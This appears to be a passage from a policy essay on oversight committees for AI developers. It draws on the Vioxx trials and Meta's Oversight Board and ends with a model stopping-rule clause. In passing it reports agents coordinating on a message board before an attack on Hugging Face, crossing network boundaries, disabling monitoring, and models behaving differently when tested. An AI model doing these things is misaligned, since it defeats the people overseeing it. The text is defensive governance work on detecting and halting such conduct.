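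The committee's chair and his wife owned about $73,000 of Merck stock, and Merck hired him as a consultant around the end of the trial. There is no public evidence that either fact affected the decision, and he had pressed Merck for the heart analysis. A ban on owning shares and on later consulting work would have been easy to adopt and would have removed the doubt.

Merck defended the trial in its reply to *What have we learnt from Vioxx?*, a critical article in the BMJ. It said the trials in its original application to sell the drug, about 60 with around 10,000 patients, had produced no statistically significant evidence that the drug caused heart problems. It also said the heart problems in VIGOR had gone through its formal procedure for checking such cases. These points make the committee's caution in 1999 easier to understand, but they do not explain why it had no rule for heart problems.

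Another rofecoxib trial, which tested whether the drug could prevent colon polyps, ended differently. According to Nissen, the monitoring committee recommended stopping because of a statistically significant increase in heart problems, and Merck withdrew Vioxx from the market on September 30, 2004. The trial compared rofecoxib with a placebo, so the increase could not be attributed to naproxen protecting the heart, which had been the excuse in VIGOR.

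Some trials had no committee at all. In 2001, Merck's own analysis of two rofecoxib trials in patients with Alzheimer's disease or memory problems found nearly three times the risk of death on the drug as on a placebo. Instead of giving the FDA this analysis promptly, Merck submitted one that counted only deaths that occurred while patients were taking their treatment (29 of 1,067 on rofecoxib and 17 of 1,075 on placebo), which made the difference look smaller. When the FDA asked questions that December, Merck revealed that one of the trials had no monitoring committee. A committee with unblinded data would have seen the deaths for itself, however Merck presented them.

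### Stopping rules for AI models

An AI developer could copy several parts of this system. It could write its rules before anyone knows which product they will delay. It could have an outside assessor do the statistician's job and send results straight to the committee. It could also count some kinds of dangerous behaviour, such as an agent crossing a network boundary, switching off monitoring or contacting another agent it should not be able to reach.

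In a drug trial, however, the committee sees results that are hidden from the managers. At an AI developer, managers see nearly everything and the committee sees only what they pass on. A developer cannot blind its engineers to a model they are building, but it can give the committee the same data at the same time.

The statistics are also harder to transfer. Around 1,200 agents shared a message board before the attack on Hugging Face, so they shouldn't be treated as 1,200 separate patients. The model may change between reviews and may behave differently if it recognises a test. There is usually no equivalent of a placebo group. Most importantly, O'Brien–Fleming boundaries require the most evidence to stop a trial at its beginning. This makes sense if stopping too early could deprive patients of a useful drug, but not if a single early failure could cause a disaster.

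Early trials that test doses of a new drug are a closer match. In the common "3+3" design, doctors give three patients a low dose. If none has a serious side effect, the next three get a higher dose. If one does, three more get the same dose. If two or more patients at that dose have serious side effects, the doctors stop raising the dose. The rule works with very few events, and everyone knows what follows from each result.

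An AI developer could set the limit at one confirmed escape, but it would then have to deal with false alarms. If monitoring software wrongly flagged one run in 10,000, a test with 50,000 runs would produce about five false alarms. Halting five runs would have little effect on the test, but halting the whole test five times might make it impossible to finish. The software could therefore stop the suspicious run at once, and a person would have a short time to decide whether to halt the rest of the test. The whole test would stop if nobody decided in time.

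Such a rule would probably have applied on June 27, 2026, when OpenAI's responders found agents using the message board, and the responders would not have had to judge how dangerous the messages were.

Some dangers are too hard to measure. Experts may disagree about whether a model gives real help to someone building a biological weapon, or whether it is hiding its intentions, but a rule can still require the committee to make a decision. For example, if two of three outside experts think a model gives dangerous help, the developer must delay the launch until the committee has voted and recorded its reasons. This is weaker than an automatic halt, but no member has to be the first to suggest a delay.

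Fixed rules also go out of date. Manheim and colleagues note that OpenAI changed ChatGPT's underlying model and the ways people could use it in less than a year, so a safety standard written for the first version would soon have been inadequate. A developer therefore has to revise its rules, but it may be tempted to do so just when a rule becomes burdensome. In the middle of a close race, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Revising the rules on fixed dates, with the committee's consent, would allow honest updates and make it harder to remove a rule the week before a launch.

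### Power over training and internal use

A committee's authority should cover training, testing and employee use as well as releases, because the attack on Hugging Face came mostly from a model that OpenAI never planned to sell.

Manheim and colleagues recommend audits during training because a model's abilities may improve suddenly, and developers then need new safeguards before they continue. An auditor who examines an earlier version may also find abilities that later training has hidden but not removed.

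A committee could approve the general rules for training runs and decide on exceptions and restarts, while staff on duty had the power to stop work immediately. It cannot approve every run, because a large developer starts so many that the committee would either delay work or approve everything without reading it. Manheim and colleagues point to crewed spaceflight, where managers gave lower-level staff more power to veto decisions if they noticed a problem. Junior staff will sometimes stop work for no good reason, and the company must not punish them for it.

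Rules for calling meetings and voting also affect whether a committee can act. If only management can call an emergency meeting, the committee may not meet in an emergency. If nearly all members must be present to vote, a single absence can prevent a decision. Both problems make it more likely that the work will continue. A sensible charter would let any member call a meeting within a day and let a small number of members order a temporary halt.

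A committee's ability to enforce its powers depends partly on their legal form. If a company breaks an ordinary contract, a court will often award money rather than order the company to keep its promise. Money would be little use to a committee that wanted to stop a model. Rights written into the company's charter or attached to a special class of stock, as at Anthropic, are usually easier to enforce. Few companies want to grant such rights, which is probably why most oversight bodies can only advise.

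### Reasons, publication and follow-up

Managers who reject a committee's advice should have to explain why in writing. The committee should also record its reasons when it lets work continue despite a known defect. The team behind the West Midlands violence tool replied to its committee in public, but nobody had even written down the decision to launch Phoenix. Writing reasons takes time, and lawyers may turn them into cautious phrases that explain very little, but members who have to sign their reasons are more likely to notice when they have none for continuing.

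Publication adds outside pressure. Manheim and colleagues want auditors to report a safety failure even if the developer fixes it before release. Otherwise a developer can build an unsafe model, let the auditors find the faults, patch them one by one and finish with a clean report. They also think auditors should be suspicious of a company that has caught no failures itself, because responsible monitoring would normally find some. This is a good rule for committees too, though a developer might respond by reporting many trivial failures.

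If publishing in full would do harm, a committee can publish late or in summary. It could at least report how often it asked for a delay, how often managers agreed, and how many repairs were tested. That would be more informative than Kolter's brief testimony about OpenAI's committee.

Follow-up takes little effort but is easy to neglect. A committee needs a list of its recommendations, with a responsible person and a due date for each. It should not close a recommendation until someone other than the person who made the fix has repeated the original test.

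The choice of investigator after a failure also affects whether outsiders believe the findings. Merck's board set up a special committee to review the company's conduct over Vioxx, and the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton did the work. The report cleared senior management, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Merck-Funded Study Backs It on Vioxx Issue*. William Bowen, the director who led the committee, said it contained no evidence that senior people had knowingly put patients at undue risk. Jay Gould, a lawyer not involved in the Merck litigation, was not surprised by the conclusion and said of lawyers in that position, "We're not paid to be impartial." The report may still be right, but a committee that wants outsiders to trust a review should choose the investigator itself and publish the findings. OpenAI's board did not publish WilmerHale's detailed report.

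### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, has more of these features than any safety committee at an AI developer. Members serve three-year terms, which the board can renew twice, and they help choose their successors.

Meta pays for its Oversight Board through a trust, which funds a separate company that contracts with the members. Meta put in $130 million in 2019 and promised another $150 million in 2022. It appoints the trustees, but it cannot take the money back just because it dislikes a decision. The arrangement seems to have worked, since the board has often ruled against Meta and continued to operate. The funding is less secure in the long run, because the money eventually runs out and Meta decides whether to add more.

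Meta's Oversight Board has narrow binding power. It can order Meta to restore a post or take it down, but it can only make recommendations about the company's general rules, and it does not control how Meta's software ranks posts or which products the company launches. In January 2025, Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. In April, the board complained that Meta had announced the changes hastily and had published nothing about their likely effect on human rights. A committee with similar powers at an AI developer could correct one harmful chatbot answer but could not stop the company from releasing the next model.

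Meta also kept important information from the board. Under a programme called cross-check, it gave posts by celebrities, politicians and other prominent users extra review before taking them down. In 2021 the company, then called Facebook, asked the board to rule on its suspension of Donald Trump's account but did not mention cross-check. When the board asked about the programme, Facebook said it affected only a small number of decisions. The Wall Street Journal then reported that the programme had covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020. The board said publicly that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming.

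The board had secure funding, protected terms and binding power, but still failed at the first step of the five-step test because it had no way to search Meta's records. A journalist with leaked documents found what the board had missed. The board recovered well, publishing a critical opinion on cross-check in December 2022 with 32 recommendations, most of which Meta accepted at least in part.

By July 2026 the board had issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations, according to Yoshino and Lemos. By the board's count, Meta had adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. This is a better record than most advisory bodies have, but the figure may overstate the board's influence. A small change to a help page and a major change to a policy each count as one recommendation, "in part" may cover very little, and Meta may have planned some of the changes anyway.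 The board separates recommendations that Meta has shown it carried out from those Meta only says it carried out, and AI committees could do the same.

The board is still active and still relies mainly on persuasion for larger questions. In March 2026 it warned of human rights risks in Meta's plan for a worldwide expansion of community notes, which let users add context to each other's posts. Yoshino and Lemos call the board a "work in progress". They want overseers of AI developers to have a duty to act, and standards that developers cannot change for their own convenience. Such standards would have helped with GPT-6 Astra, whose safeguards OpenAI had not yet written into its framework.

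### The bodies compared

The table covers the main bodies discussed so far. "Result" means what happened in the most important known case.

| Body | Appointment | Information | Power | Publication | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's nonprofit board, 2023 | Sitting directors | Mostly from managers | Dismiss the chief executive | One short statement | Dismissed him; he returned in five days |
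| Deployment Safety Board | OpenAI and Microsoft | Models that the companies submitted | Review before release | None | A version of GPT-4 reached users in India before review |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The foundation's board | Managers, directors, safety staff, and now assessors | Delay or halt a release; unclear before that | Confidential | Two formal requests for delay; no sign that it knew of the warnings before the Hugging Face breach |
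| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Sitting trustees, after consulting the company | Notice of some major actions; the rest unclear | Elect and remove four of seven directors | No duty to publish | No known intervention; one seat empty for at least five months |
| Axon's ethics board | Axon at first | What Axon shared | Advise | Occasional reports | Nine members resigned; Axon paused the drone |
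| West Midlands ethics committee | Police force and commissioner | Papers from project teams | Advise | Minutes, advice and replies | Advised rejection; police apparently never used the tool |
| Phoenix's project committees | Mostly led by the project's executives or their staff | The executives | None independent of the executives | None | Phoenix launched with known defects |
| Canada's Auditor General | Government, with Parliament's approval | Emails, files and interviews | Investigate and recommend | Full reports | Found what executives knew, two years later |
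| Outside assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI, by contract | Access under contract | None over the work | Subject to redaction | Found flaws in monitoring, which OpenAI says it fixed |
| VIGOR's monitoring committee | Merck | Unblinded results | Recommend stopping | None during the trial | Saw excess heart problems and let the trial continue |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta at first, then largely the board | Meta's answers and public sources | Bind Meta on individual posts | Decisions and reasons | Overruled Meta on posts, but Meta withheld facts about cross-check |

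The Auditor General had the best information but became involved only after the damage was done. VIGOR's committee saw the danger in time, with excellent information, but had no rule for responding to it. A body at an AI developer would need early information, authority over the work, and a rule already in force before any argument about the launch date begins.

### A model clause for a stopping rule

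The following clause is a starting point for a committee's charter. Its time limits are examples, and a developer should test them in a drill before relying on them.

> This rule applies to training, testing, internal use and release. A stopping event occurs when a model crosses a network or system boundary without permission, disables or evades monitoring, or communicates with another model that the developer meant to isolate it from. The developer's systems must halt the affected run at once. Within 30 minutes, the person on duty must either record why the alert is false or halt all related runs; otherwise, the systems must halt them automatically. Nobody needs a manager's approval to halt work, and the developer must not penalise anyone for doing so in good faith. Within 24 hours of a confirmed event, the developer must give the committee and its outside assessor the original records and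 the names of those who decided what to do. Related work may restart only after someone who did not design the repair has repeated the conditions that led to the event, and the committee has approved the restart and recorded its reasons. Every three months, the committee must publish the number of stopping events, halts and restarts, but it may withhold details that would help an attacker. The developer may change this rule only with the committee's consent, and never during a halt.
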